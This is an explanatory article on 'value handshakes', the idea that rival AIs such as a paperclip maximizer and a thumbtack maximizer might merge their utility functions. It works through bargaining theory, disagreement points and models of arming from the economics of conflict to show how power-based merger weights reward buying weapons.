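# Disagreement points and the incentive to arm before rival AIs merge their aims

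## How two agents merge their aims, and what the disagreement point does

A value handshake, or merger, is an agreement by which two agents with different aims create or become a single agent that pursues a combination of both. The idea comes from writing about advanced AI, since two programs might be able to inspect each other's code and rewrite their own, which people cannot do. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai (2019) expected AIs to coordinate much more easily than humans by combining their utility functions, which are numerical scores for how much an agent wants each outcome. Dai traced discussion of the idea back to at least 2009. The underlying theory comes from economics. Since John Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining, economists have tried to work out which of the many possible deals two parties will, or should, agree to. Most of their answers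 depend on what each party would get if the talks failed.

If talks between armed rivals fail, the result may be war. A side that would do well in that war can ask for its aims to get more weight in the merger, which gives each side a reason to buy weapons before the talks begin. An agreement meant to spare both sides a war could therefore still lead them to spend resources preparing for one.

### Why rivals might merge rather than fight

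The blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, imagined an AI from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting an AI from the Andromeda galaxy that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If they fought, either might lose everything, both would have to divert resources from paperclips or thumbtacks to armies, and the winner might end up too weak to hold off a third party. The loser might also have a scorched-earth strategy, which in the worst case could destroy the universe. And if both could predict the result, they would learn nothing by fighting. So if they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they could both rewrite themselves as one successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander thought this better than splitting the universe between them, because the successor could use each resource for whichever product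 it suits, and an outside attacker would face a single opponent.

Economists who study war find reasons to settle that don't depend on superintelligence. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) first note that if fighting would destroy part of the prize, both sides do better by dividing all of it according to their odds of winning. Most people also dislike large gambles, which favors a certain settlement over an uncertain war. Even without destruction or risk aversion, a winner-takes-all outcome can divide resources inefficiently, as when a conqueror holds more land than its people can work while the refugees have too little.

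Costs like these do not guarantee peace. Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003) models war as costly bargaining and shows that two states may fight even when each knows everything about the other and both would prefer some available settlement. Some agents would also rather gamble than accept a sure half. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) gives the example of an agent whose utility grows with the square of its resources. Half the universe is worth only a quarter as much to this agent as the whole, so it would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything.

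### From two utility functions to one

A merged agent needs one objective where its parents had two. The standard proposal is a weighted sum,

$$w_A U_A + w_B U_B,$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the parents' utility functions and the merger weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ set how much each one counts. The case for a sum rests on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which neither party can gain without the other losing. Two parties designing a common agent would want it on the frontier, since anywhere short of it one of them could gain for free. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, cite a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi: if the parties share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a policy on the frontier is one that maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

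*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a short proof. Each policy the merged agent could follow can be plotted as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. If the agent can also choose between policies by a random draw at the outset, the points fill a convex region, meaning one without dents. At any point on the region's outer edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the two weights.

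Critch shows that if A and B have different beliefs, fixed weights generally miss the frontier, and the agent should shift its priorities towards whichever party predicted its observations better. Suppose the weights start at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the agent then observes something that A had given a 30% probability and B 60%. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.18 and 0.24, so the new priorities, scaled to sum to 1, are about 0.43 and 0.57. Both parties will agree to this rule beforehand because each expects to be the better predictor. When they agree about the odds, they have nothing to bet on, so the weights stay fixed and the parties only have to choose them.

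### The disagreement point

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which point on the frontier the parties will pick, so bargaining theory adds a disagreement point, which is the pair of utilities they get if they reach no agreement. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) defines a bargaining problem as this point together with the set of utility pairs the parties could reach. For rivals who would otherwise fight, the natural disagreement point is their fighting payoffs, meaning what each expects to have after a war. The paper also points out that this approach assumes only the utilities matter to the choice of outcome. A high fighting payoff therefore has the same effect whether it comes from good farmland or from missiles.

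Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. In Tomasik's example, two factions race to build the first general AI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. The ecologists care more about large animals and diversity than about the number of insects, so both sides would prefer some deals to a gamble on who wins, and the frontier of possible deals bulges outwards. Tomasik models this frontier as $E = 100 - W^2/100$, where $E$ is the ecologists' utility and $W$ is the welfarists'. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning the race, the disagreement point is 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. Nash's solution then gives the ecologists about 89 and the welfarists about 33.

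The slope of the curve at that point fixes the merger weights. One more unit for the welfarists there costs the ecologists two thirds of a unit. A merged agent will stop at exactly that point if it counts a welfarist unit two thirds as heavily as an ecologist unit, which means weights of 0.4 and 0.6. With more weight on the welfarists it would move along the curve in their favour, and with less it would move back. The ecologists thus have an 80% chance of victory, a merger weight of 0.6 and a payoff of 89, all in the same deal. At even odds their weight would have been about 0.45 and their payoff 63. A better prospect in the fight buys a heavier weight, but the two numbers need not match, and Alexander's step from a 60% chance to a 60–40 mix is a simplification. (The weights also depend on the units. Had the ecologists scored victory at 1,000, the same deal would need their weight to shrink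 tenfold relative to the welfarists'.)

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares Nash's solution with two others: the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for, and the egalitarian solution, which makes the smaller gain as large as possible. The solutions give different results when the parties differ in their attitude to risk. In one of the paper's examples, two agents divide a pie and get nothing if they fail to agree. One is risk neutral, and the other is risk averse, with a utility equal to the square root of its share. Nash's solution gives the risk-neutral agent two thirds of the pie, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62%.

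### When the frontier is straight

Suppose instead that A and B have 100 units of resources to divide and both value them linearly, so that half as much is half as good. B gains whatever A gives up, so the frontier is a straight line. Economists call this transferable utility. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that money can also make the frontier straight, if both parties value money linearly and have enough of it to pay each other for any change in the deal. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions then both maximize the total surplus and split it equally.

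A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so weights cannot single out a point between its ends. If A has a weight of 0.58 and B has 0.42, each unit that goes to A adds 0.58 to the merged agent's objective and each unit that goes to B adds 0.42, so the agent gives all 100 units to A. The same happens whenever A's weight is above one half. B gets everything when A's weight is below one half, and all divisions tie at exactly one half. For example, suppose one parent wants as many paperclips as possible, the other wants as many thumbtacks as possible, and both products take the same resources to make. A successor that gives paperclips a weight of 60 and thumbtacks a weight of 40 would make only paperclips.

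A lottery over weights fixes this. Before the merged agent does anything else, the parties make one random draw that gives it a 58% chance of serving only A and a 42% chance of serving only B. In expectation, A gets 58 units and B gets 42. Critch's model includes a draw of this kind, which is made once and never revisited. cousin it, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the general rule that parties can merge without any chance element where the frontier curves, but toss coins to decide which agent to become where it is flat. The lottery also suits Tomasik's agent with the squared utility, which can have its 50% chance of everything without a war.

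The draw has to be binding, because the loser has nothing more to gain from the deal and has a strong incentive to back out afterward. Parties that care only about expected amounts could avoid this problem by choosing equal weights and writing the 58–42 division into the contract as a tie-break. But the contract rather than the weights would then determine the outcome, which is a good reason to focus on the share each party actually gets.

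### A fight over 100 units

Suppose A and B are competing for 100 units of resources. A fight would destroy 20 units, and the winner would take the other 80. A would win with probability 60%, so A's expected payoff from fighting is 0.6 × 80 = 48 units and B's is 32. Neither will accept less than its own expected payoff, since either can fight instead. Any division that gives A between 48 and 68 units therefore leaves neither side worse off than fighting would.

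The split-the-surplus rule picks one division in that range by giving each party its fighting payoff plus half of the 20 units that a fight would have destroyed, so A gets 58 and B gets 42. Nash's solution gives the same answer, because $(x-48)(68-x)$, the product of the gains when A gets $x$, is largest at $x = 58$.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas write the rule as a formula. If a fraction $\varphi$ of the total would survive a fight and A would win with probability $p$, then A's share of the total is

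$$\varphi p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\varphi).$$

This rule blends two cruder ones, dividing by the odds of winning and splitting equally. The more a war would destroy, the closer the result is to an equal split and the less the odds matter. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that, for risk-neutral parties, several models of bargaining by alternating offers lead to the same division. This gives some reason to think the rule describes what bargainers would do as well as what an arbitrator might recommend.

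Now suppose that A buys weapons before the talks and raises its chance of winning to 70%. The fighting payoffs become 56 and 24, and splitting the surplus equally gives 66 and 34. Nobody has fought and there are still 100 units to share, but 8 of them have moved from B to A. If A pays for the weapons out of other funds, it gains from any weapons that cost less than 8 units. If the parties instead divided the 100 units in proportion to their chances of winning, the split would move from 60–40 to 70–30, and A could pay up to 10. B can arm in response, and there are formal models of what happens then.

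Building weapons that win wars is one of several ways an agent can move the disagreement point. With 100 units to divide along a straight frontier, the split-the-surplus rule gives A 50 units plus half the difference between its fighting payoff and B's. A can therefore increase its share by raising its own fighting payoff or by lowering B's. The table compares four investments, each starting from fighting payoffs of 48 and 32, and ignores the resources each investment uses.

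| What A acquires | Fighting payoffs (A, B) | Shares (A, B) | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive capacity: 10 more units to divide, with a fight still destroying a fifth of the total | 52.8, 35.2 | 63.8, 46.2 | 5.8 |
| Defensive capacity: A keeps 10 units that a fight would have destroyed | 58, 32 | 63, 37 | 5 |
| Seizing capacity: A's chance of winning rises to 70% | 56, 24 | 66, 34 | 8 |
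| Purely destructive capacity: a fight costs B 10 more units and gains A nothing | 48, 22 | 63, 37 | 5 |

Only the factory makes B better off. It adds 10 units to the world, but A has to share them with B, which gets 4.2. If the factory and the weapons cost the same, A does better to buy the weapons, even though they add no units.

Real equipment rarely fits a single row. A missile shield, for example, protects A's cities and also makes it safer for A to attack. The last row is still worth naming separately, because the capacity it describes works without any prospect of victory. Alexander's scorched-earth strategy belongs there, and Slantchev's result depends on states' ability to hurt each other. A threat, in the strict sense, is a commitment to use such a capacity if the other side refuses a demand, even though using it would not benefit the threatener.

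The calculation so far assumes that only A can arm. It doesn't show whether a rule that ties shares to fighting payoffs still rewards arming when both sides can arm and both anticipate it. If it does, the parties need a different rule, one that they can justify to each other and that the stronger party will keep. Bargaining rules differ in threat sensitivity, which is how much a party's share changes when its fighting payoff changes. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, found that between evenly matched parties, the least sensitive of the rules they compared leaves both best off.

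## The case for weights that follow the likely outcome of a fight

The most direct answer to the problem of arming is to accept that the stronger side will get more, and to set merger weights by what each party could expect from a fight. Supporters argue that the stronger party would refuse any other deal, or sign it and break it later. Whether or not strength deserves a reward, they see no more reliable basis for a deal between agents with no court or government above them.

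In Alexander's story of the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, the two merge their values "in proportion to their strength (or chance of military victory, or whatever)". The story comes from *The Hour I First Believed*, which he posted on the blog Slate Star Codex on 1 April 2018. LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, quotes it on its page about values handshakes. Alexander's post was an April Fools' Day speculation about God rather than a theory of bargaining, and "or whatever" leaves open which measure of strength should count. In a later part, which the LessWrong page omits, he suggests that merging AIs might give weaker members extra weight, since each of them could have turned out weak itself.

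Tomasik had proposed much the same weighting in 2013, with each side's share of a compromise depending on its chance of winning if both kept fighting for everything. That chance roughly follows a side's money, technology, political support and room to grow. A small movement that expects to become large should therefore hold out for more than its present strength would justify, just as a promising startup's founders may turn down an early offer.

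### Fearon's bargaining range

Much of the theory behind this view comes from the study of war between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight when both sides could have agreed on the same settlement beforehand and avoided the losses of war.

In Fearon's model, A and B dispute a territory of size 1, and $x$ is the part that goes to A. If they fight, A wins everything with probability $p$ and otherwise gets nothing. War costs A $c_A$ and B $c_B$, so fighting is worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. If neither side likes or dislikes risk, both prefer a peaceful division to war whenever

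$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

This bargaining range is $c_A + c_B$ wide, so it exists as long as war costs anything. In Fearon's example, two players can agree on a split of $100, or each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Fearon then looked for reasons rational states might miss such a bargain, and found two convincing and a third weaker. One of the convincing reasons is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reason to bluff. If both players in the example felt sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance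 if it attacked at once. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose that holding the whole territory is worth 1 per year, each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, and B would lose 1 by fighting, whether or not it won. Holding the territory forever is then worth 10. A has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and will have a 70% chance from next year on. If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If B waits, A will be able to demand 80% of the territory every year from next year on, because B would do no better by fighting. Even if A hands over everything this year, B gets only 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Both sides would be better off if A could commit to limiting its later demands, but it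 can't, so B attacks.

The weaker reason is that some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as the Spanish throne, over which France and Prussia went to war in 1870. Fearon replied that rivals can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that because both sides lose something by fighting, there is an agreement they both prefer even when the prize can't be divided. The difficulty, he argued, is making both sides keep it.

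An irreversible merger would remove the commitment problem, because A could no longer use its later strength against B. But the parties would still have to decide whether to base their weights on the odds of a fight this year or next year. B would argue for this year's odds, which give A a 30% chance of winning, while A would argue for next year's, which give it a 70% chance.

### Why a deal should match power

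In the example with 100 units, A has no selfish reason to accept less than the 48 it expects from a war, whatever B considers fair. It might accept less out of goodwill, but a rival AI that cares only about paperclips has no such motive.

Supporters can add that the two sides might agree about power, even though they may never agree about fairness. *Gains from trade*, a forum post separate from Tomasik's essay, recounts an attempt by people at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group in Oxford, to find a single way of resolving negotiations. They thought the answer was to weight the parties' utility functions and maximise the sum, but every way of choosing the weights had problems. In a war between two given sides, by contrast, each side has some true probability of winning. Fearon draws on Harsanyi's argument that two rational agents with the same information should reach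 the same estimate of that probability. AIs that can read each other's code might come closer to such agreement than states ever have.

In practice, the parties' estimates could still be far apart. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and a war involving them would use new kinds of weapons. Goldstein is writing about AIs and humans, but rival AIs could face the same difficulties wherever they cannot fully inspect each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* adds that satellite images can give an idea of a data center's capacity but reveal much less about the algorithms running in it. Each party also has a reason to exaggerate its strength if strength sets its weight. The true odds may be a matter of fact, but that helps only if the parties can check them.

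A third argument is that a deal that gives a strong party very little leaves it with a reason to overturn the deal later. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, modelled two states that take turns proposing divisions of a territory and can attack instead of answering. The risk of war depends on the gap between what each state already has and what it could expect to win by fighting. When the gap is small, fighting costs more than it could gain, and neither state attacks. As the gap grows, war generally becomes more likely if the states are unsure of each other's willingness to fight. The argument matters less for a merger that nobody can undo than for one that happens in stages or that the parties doubt will hold.

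### Why 60–40 differs from 58–42

These arguments support giving more to the stronger side, but they don't determine exactly how much more. In the 100-unit example, Alexander's rule gives A 60 and B 40 if it is read as a division of resources, while the split-the-surplus rule gives A 58 and B 42.

The two rules differ in how they treat the 20 units that peace saves. To get from its fighting payoff of 48 to 60, A must receive 12 of them, which leaves 8 for B. Weighting by the chance of victory therefore uses A's strength twice, first to set what each side would get from a war and then to divide the savings from avoiding one. The split-the-surplus rule uses it only once. If $\varphi$ is the fraction of the total that would survive a fight, the difference between the two shares for A is

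$$p - \left[\varphi p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\varphi)\right] = (1-\varphi)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The difference here is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 units in 100. It grows as the odds become more lopsided and war becomes more destructive. If A had a 90% chance of winning and a fight would destroy half of everything, weighting by the chance of victory would give 90–10, while splitting the surplus equally would give 70–30.

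Weighting by the chance of victory is simpler to apply because the parties have to agree on only one number. Splitting the surplus also requires them to know how much a war would hurt each side, which each can misstate. The simpler rule also gives no reward for purely destructive weapons, which gained A 5 units when the parties split the surplus. But it gives a larger reward for weapons that win wars, 10 units instead of 8 in the earlier example.

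### The floor and the division above it

The case for following power mixes a claim about the least a party will accept with a claim about what it should get. A's fighting payoff may set the minimum it will accept in any deal, which is 48. Even if so, it doesn't follow that fighting payoffs should also determine who gets the 20 units the parties save by not fighting.

Finding the deals that both sides would accept and choosing among them are separate steps, but they are easy to confuse because they can give the same answer. If fighting destroyed nothing and both parties valued resources linearly, their fighting payoffs would be 60 and 40. These add up to the whole 100, so 60–40 would be the only division that both could accept. Tomasik credits Fearon with observing that the settlement should roughly match each side's chance of winning, but Fearon's argument establishes only a range of acceptable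 deals. Tomasik's appendix keeps the steps apart by first listing all the deals that leave nobody worse off than fighting and then using bargaining theory to choose among them.

The choice of weights can depend on more than the odds of winning a fight. In one of Tomasik's examples, a paperclip maximizer has twice the power of a staple maximizer, which suggests a division of two thirds to one third. But suppose someone designs a staple that can hold paperclips. The staple maximizer can now offer to put some paperclips inside its staples in exchange for more than a third of the resources, although its chance of winning a fight has not changed.

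The floor requires only that an agent will not take less when it can get more. Models of war and peace generally respect it, but even with the same fighting payoffs they divide the rest in very different ways. Fearon describes a version in which A makes a demand that B can only accept or fight. A then takes everything above B's fighting payoff, which would give A 68 units in the running example. In Powell's 2006 article, B makes the offer and keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting, leaving A with 48. The bargaining models that Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite give A 58.

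In Powell's 1996 model, when both sides know each other's payoffs, the payoff from fighting may not affect the outcome. Suppose A holds 55 of the 100 units. Neither side would gain by fighting, so neither can credibly demand more, and the division stays the same. If A's odds of winning improve from 60% to 65%, its fighting payoff rises from 48 to 52, but the division still doesn't change. B has to make a concession only when that payoff passes 55, and then it offers just enough to prevent an attack.

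The best remaining argument for letting power shape the division is that a deal close to the floor may fail if the agreed odds are wrong. In the table, a fight still destroys 20 units, and both sides would accept each division at the agreed odds of 60%. The last column gives the true odds at which neither side would do better by fighting.

| Division (A, B) | Gain over fighting (A, B) | A's chance of winning at which the deal holds |
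|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 2, 18 | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| 58, 42 | 10, 10 | 47.5% to 72.5% |
| 60, 40 | 12, 8 | 50% to 75% |
| 68, 32 | 20, 0 | 60% to 85% |

An equal division respects the floor, but A would have a reason to fight if its true odds were only 3 points better than the parties thought. The 58–42 division can absorb an error of 12.5 points in either direction, while the 60–40 division can absorb an error of only 10 points in B's favour. Concern for stability therefore gives some support to dividing the surplus above the floor evenly, and less to weighting by the chance of victory. But if the parties know the odds exactly and the merger is permanent, every division in the table is equally safe, and they could choose on other grounds.

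### What supporters concede about strength

Tomasik admits that this kind of compromise amounts to "might makes right" and conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. A party may count every being equally in its own values, but the bargain will still give more to those with more power. In Tomasik's example, a compromise between a farmer who supports slavery and everyone else would be at least 99% against slavery, because its opponents now have far more power. The rule gives a good result here because the stronger side is right, but it would have favoured slaveholders where they were stronger. Those who cannot fight have a floor of zero, and they get something only if a stronger party cares about them.

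Even under the weaker claim that fighting payoffs are only a floor, strength brings some reward. If A's odds of winning rose to 90%, it would expect 72 units from a fight, so B could keep at most 28 under any deal A would sign.

The parties can also buy strength. In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), states choose how much to arm in each period. Their arms help them deter attacks and take territory, and also influence how they settle disputes. Powell (2006) notes that many models of war leave out the cost of acquiring military power. The 1995 bargaining range takes each side's odds as given, so it shows that armed rivals gain by settling but leaves out what they spent on arms. Some supporters hope that good enough forecasts would let rivals bargain on the basis of the weapons each could build, without building them.

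## The case that such weights pay both sides to arm

If merger weights follow power, each side can raise its weight by acquiring more power. Jack Hirshleifer began modelling this kind of contest in the 1980s, as a choice between producing goods and taking what others have produced. Trygve Haavelmo had published a similar model in 1954, but according to *Economics of Conflict* it had no visible effect on the field. Stergios Skaperdas, Michelle Garfinkel and Constantinos Syropoulos later studied rivals who arm and then settle. In their models, two sides that never fight can lose more by arming than a war would have destroyed.

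### Why both sides arm when neither will fight

Suppose A and B each have $R$ units of resources. Each spends some of them on guns, $G_A$ and $G_B$, and turns the rest into goods, which go into a common pie of $2R - G_A - G_B$. "Guns" can mean anything that improves a side's odds in a fight but produces nothing. The parties then divide the pie peacefully according to their chances of winning, and A's chance is

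$$\frac{G_A}{G_A+G_B}.$$

A formula like this, which turns both sides' arms into a chance of winning, is a contest function.

The parties can't stay unarmed, because A could then buy a single gun and claim the whole pie. Suppose instead that both have $G$ guns. One more would raise A's share by about $1/(4G)$, and the pie contains $2(R-G)$, so A would gain $(R-G)/(2G)$. The gun also takes one unit out of the pie, but A loses only half of that unit, since the other half would have gone to B. A therefore keeps buying until

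$$\frac{R-G}{2G}=\frac{1}{2},$$

which happens at $G = R/2$. B faces the same choice, so both spend half of what they have.

If each side starts with 50 units and buys 25 guns, the pie shrinks from 100 to 50, and each gets 25. They would also have split the pie equally if neither had armed, but each would have got 50. Yet neither side can do better by changing only its own purchase. If A bought 24 or 26 guns while B kept 25, A would get 24.98. If both stopped at 10 guns, each would get 40, but A could then raise its share to 41.4 by buying an eleventh.

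The incentive to arm doesn't depend on B bearing half the cost of A's guns. Suppose the parties compete for a fixed prize of 100 and each pays for its own guns out of other funds. When each has G guns, one more gains A $100/(4G)$ and costs it one unit, so both stop at 25 again. Together they spend half the value of the prize.

### When only part of the share follows arms

Now suppose that only a fraction $s$ of the division follows relative arms, and the parties split the rest equally. A's share becomes

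$$s\,\frac{G_A}{G_A+G_B}+\frac{1-s}{2},$$

so $s$ is a simple measure of threat sensitivity. An extra gun gains A only $s$ times as much as before and still costs it half a unit, so each side buys

$$G=\frac{sR}{1+s}.$$

The split-the-surplus rule has exactly this form, with $s$ equal to $\varphi$, the fraction of the pie that would survive a war. In the running example, a fight destroys a fifth of the total, so $s$ is 0.8. Each side then spends 22.2 of its 50 units on guns and ends up with 27.8. Arming therefore uses up 44% of their initial resources, more than the 20% of the pie that the war they avoid would have destroyed.

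Both would do worse by fighting. Each would buy 25 guns, and the war would destroy a fifth of what remained, leaving each with an expected 20. Dividing the pie by the odds of winning, the literal reading of Alexander's 60–40 mix, leaves each with 25. Splitting the surplus therefore has another advantage over weighting by the chance of victory, because it gives each side less reason to arm. This advantage grows as war becomes more destructive. Under the split-the-surplus rule, each side buys 16.7 guns if war would destroy half of what remains, and 4.5 if it would destroy nine tenths. These figures assume that war destroys part of the prize, whoever wins. The incentive to arm is different if a weapon harms only the rival.

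The parties could try to agree on a smaller $s$. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012), in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming*, treat $s$ as a norm and take its value as given, though they suggest that a society's history and outsiders' influence could shape it. An $s$ of zero describes what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "cross-my-heart" society, whose members keep their promises and need no weapons. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas then ask which norms could survive if either side could still arm and attack. In their version the prize stays fixed and each side pays for its own guns, so with a prize of 100 each side buys $25s$ guns.

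A norm of ignoring guns altogether fails in the running example. With nobody armed, A could buy one gun, refuse to settle and take the 80 units that survive the fight, which beats an equal share of 50. Such a norm is stable only if fighting destroys at least half the prize. When it destroys less, the lowest stable value is

$$s = 1-2\sqrt{\varphi(1-\varphi)},$$

or 0.2 in this case. Each side then holds 5 guns and keeps 45 units. The best a cheater can do is buy 15 guns and attack, which gives it three chances in four of winning 80 units. After paying for the guns it expects 45, so it gains nothing. Under the split-the-surplus rule each side would have bought 20 guns and kept 30. There is a lot of room to cut arming, then, even among parties that can't enforce promises about weapons. But nothing guarantees that they will find the better norm, and in this model an outright fight is always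 a possible equilibrium too.

Real states spend far less than half of what they have on arms. Garfinkel and colleagues cite 2008 figures ranging from under 1% to more than 10% of GDP. They attribute part of the gap to secure property, since nobody arms over income that rivals cannot take. In their model, if a tenth of the parties' combined income is open to dispute and $s$ is 0.8, the parties spend 4% of the total on guns. France and Germany kept armies facing each other for four decades before the First World War, and now have an open border. But a merger that combined everything two agents want could open everything they own to dispute, and the model's higher figures would then apply.

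### How decisive an advantage is

The contest function above gives a side with twice as many guns two chances in three of winning. A more general version raises each side's guns to a power $m$:

$$p=\frac{G_A^m}{G_A^m+G_B^m}.$$

The exponent $m$ measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. A high $m$ means luck matters little and the better-armed side usually wins. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) suggests that $m$ was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

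When both sides have $G$ guns, one more gun raises A's share by $ms/(4G)$ instead of $s/(4G)$. Each side therefore buys

$$G=\frac{msR}{1+ms}.$$

The table applies this to two sides with 50 units each.

| Decisiveness, $m$ | Chance of winning with 10% more guns | Chance of winning with twice as many | Guns each, dividing by the odds | Guns each, splitting the surplus when war destroys a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
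| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 16.7 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 25.0 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 33.3 | 30.8 |
| 5 | 62% | 97% | 41.7 | 40.0 |

When a small lead almost guarantees victory, each side has a strong reason to build a few more guns than its rival. Both do so, so neither gets ahead, and they stop only when so little is left to divide that a larger share is no longer worth the extra guns. At an exponent of 5, the two sides put about four fifths of their resources into weapons. The choice between the two rules also matters less there, because the split-the-surplus rule saves only 1.7 guns per side. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) concluded that a system without a higher authority can last only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above what the parties need to survive.

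How much weight to put on these numbers depends on whether the formula is right, and *Economics of Conflict* knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions as of 2006. In the ratio formula a single gun against an unarmed rival wins everything, which is why peace without weapons is impossible. An alternative bases the odds on the difference between the two arsenals:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(G_B-G_A)}}.$$

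In this version, having a few guns against a rival with none gives only a small advantage. In the 100-unit example, if the parties divide by the odds, neither arms at all as long as $k$ is 0.02 or less. At 0.02, ten guns against none would win 55% of the time. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that this version can lead to peace, submission, insurgency or war, and that advances in weaponry are an important driver of conflict. So power-based weights make an arms race inevitable whenever a small arsenal is enough to overwhelm an unarmed rival, but not in every case.

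### What happens to the richer and more productive side

In the basic model, power-based weights don't favor the side that brings more to the merger. Suppose A starts with 70 units and B with 30, and they divide the pie by their odds of winning. Each side still buys 25 guns and ends up with 25 units. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to lose from a smaller pie and more to gain from a larger share of it, so it puts a larger part of its resources into guns.

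Differences in productivity have a stronger effect. Suppose both sides again start with 50 units, but A can turn each unit into four units of goods, while B still makes one. A now gives up four times as much output per gun as B does, so B makes twice as many guns and gets two thirds of the goods, or 83.3 units. A produces most of the goods but gets 41.7 units, compared with the 200 it would have had with secure property.

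A's payoff is still higher than the 25 units it would have had without the better technology, but most of the benefit goes to B. In related work that Skaperdas describes, a country can even lose by adopting a superior technology that costs it nothing. Skaperdas also points to the peoples of Central Asia who repeatedly conquered richer, settled states. But he warns against taking the link between low productivity and power too literally, because it need not hold under more general assumptions about production, and some productive countries are also powerful. The finding that initial resources don't matter is also limited, because a side with more resources generally has more power if the parties are risk averse or their goods complement each other. Even so, the model weakens one possible defense of power-based weights, that each side's strength roughly reflects what it contributes.

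### Three rules for dividing land

The straight-line examples allow only one symmetric bargaining solution, so Anbarci and colleagues used a model with a curved Pareto frontier to compare several. Two sides dispute a piece of land. Each also has human capital, which it can use as labor or to make guns, and may have some undisputed land. Land and labor together produce output, but each extra acre adds less than the one before. After arming, the sides can fight over the disputed land, with the winner taking all of it, or divide it, which both prefer.

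The paper compares three rules. The split-the-surplus rule starts from the payoffs each side would get in a fight. The equal-sacrifice rule starts from each side's ideal payoff, which is the most it could get while leaving the other side no worse off than in a fight, and has both sides fall short of their ideals by the same amount. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses both fighting payoffs and ideal payoffs.

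The three rules respond differently to power, as a small example shows. Suppose 100 acres are in dispute, each side has 100 units of human capital, and output is the square root of acres times labor. With even odds, all three rules give each side 50 acres. The table's first column shows how much land A gains if its chance of winning rises to 60% without A using any resources. The other columns show what happens when both sides choose how many guns to build, knowing which rule they will use, under the simplest contest function.

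| Rule | Acres A gains when its odds rise from 50% to 60% | Guns each | Output each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 14.0 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 10.7 | 35.0 | 57.0 |
| Equal sacrifice | 8.2 | 26.8 | 60.5 |

Anbarci and colleagues proved that guns fall and payoffs rise in this order whenever the two sides are alike. Each side gets half the land under every rule, so payoffs differ only because some rules leave more labor to work it. If the sides expected to fight, each would make 50 guns and have an expected output of 35.4. With no guns, each would produce 70.7.

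The proof compares how much one more gun benefits its owner under each rule. Making the gun uses up the same output in every case, so only its effect on the division matters. Under the split-the-surplus rule, a higher fighting payoff for A counts directly in A's favor. Under equal sacrifice, the higher payoff counts only because B must leave A a little more land to keep A from fighting, which lowers B's ideal payoff. But B would hold most of the land in its ideal outcome, and losing an acre would reduce its output only a little. The same gun therefore changes the ideal payoffs less than the fighting payoffs. The incentive under Kalai-Smorodinsky is a weighted average of the incentives under the other two rules.

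Anbarci and colleagues take this as a reason to value norms against making threats. If denouncing threats helps to keep a less sensitive rule in place, both sides can spend less on arms, even though diplomats may look like hypocrites when their own governments are arming. In the example, though, even under the best of the three rules, each side puts more than a quarter of its human capital into guns.

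### Unequal parties

When the parties differ enough, one may do better under a rule that is worse for the other. Anbarci and colleagues could not rank the rules mathematically in that case, so they ran numerical simulations. Equal sacrifice could stop being the best rule for both sides, but only when their endowments or technology differed substantially. Neither of the other two rules was ever best for both. Equal sacrifice can also lose its advantage when very different parties fight over something of little value.

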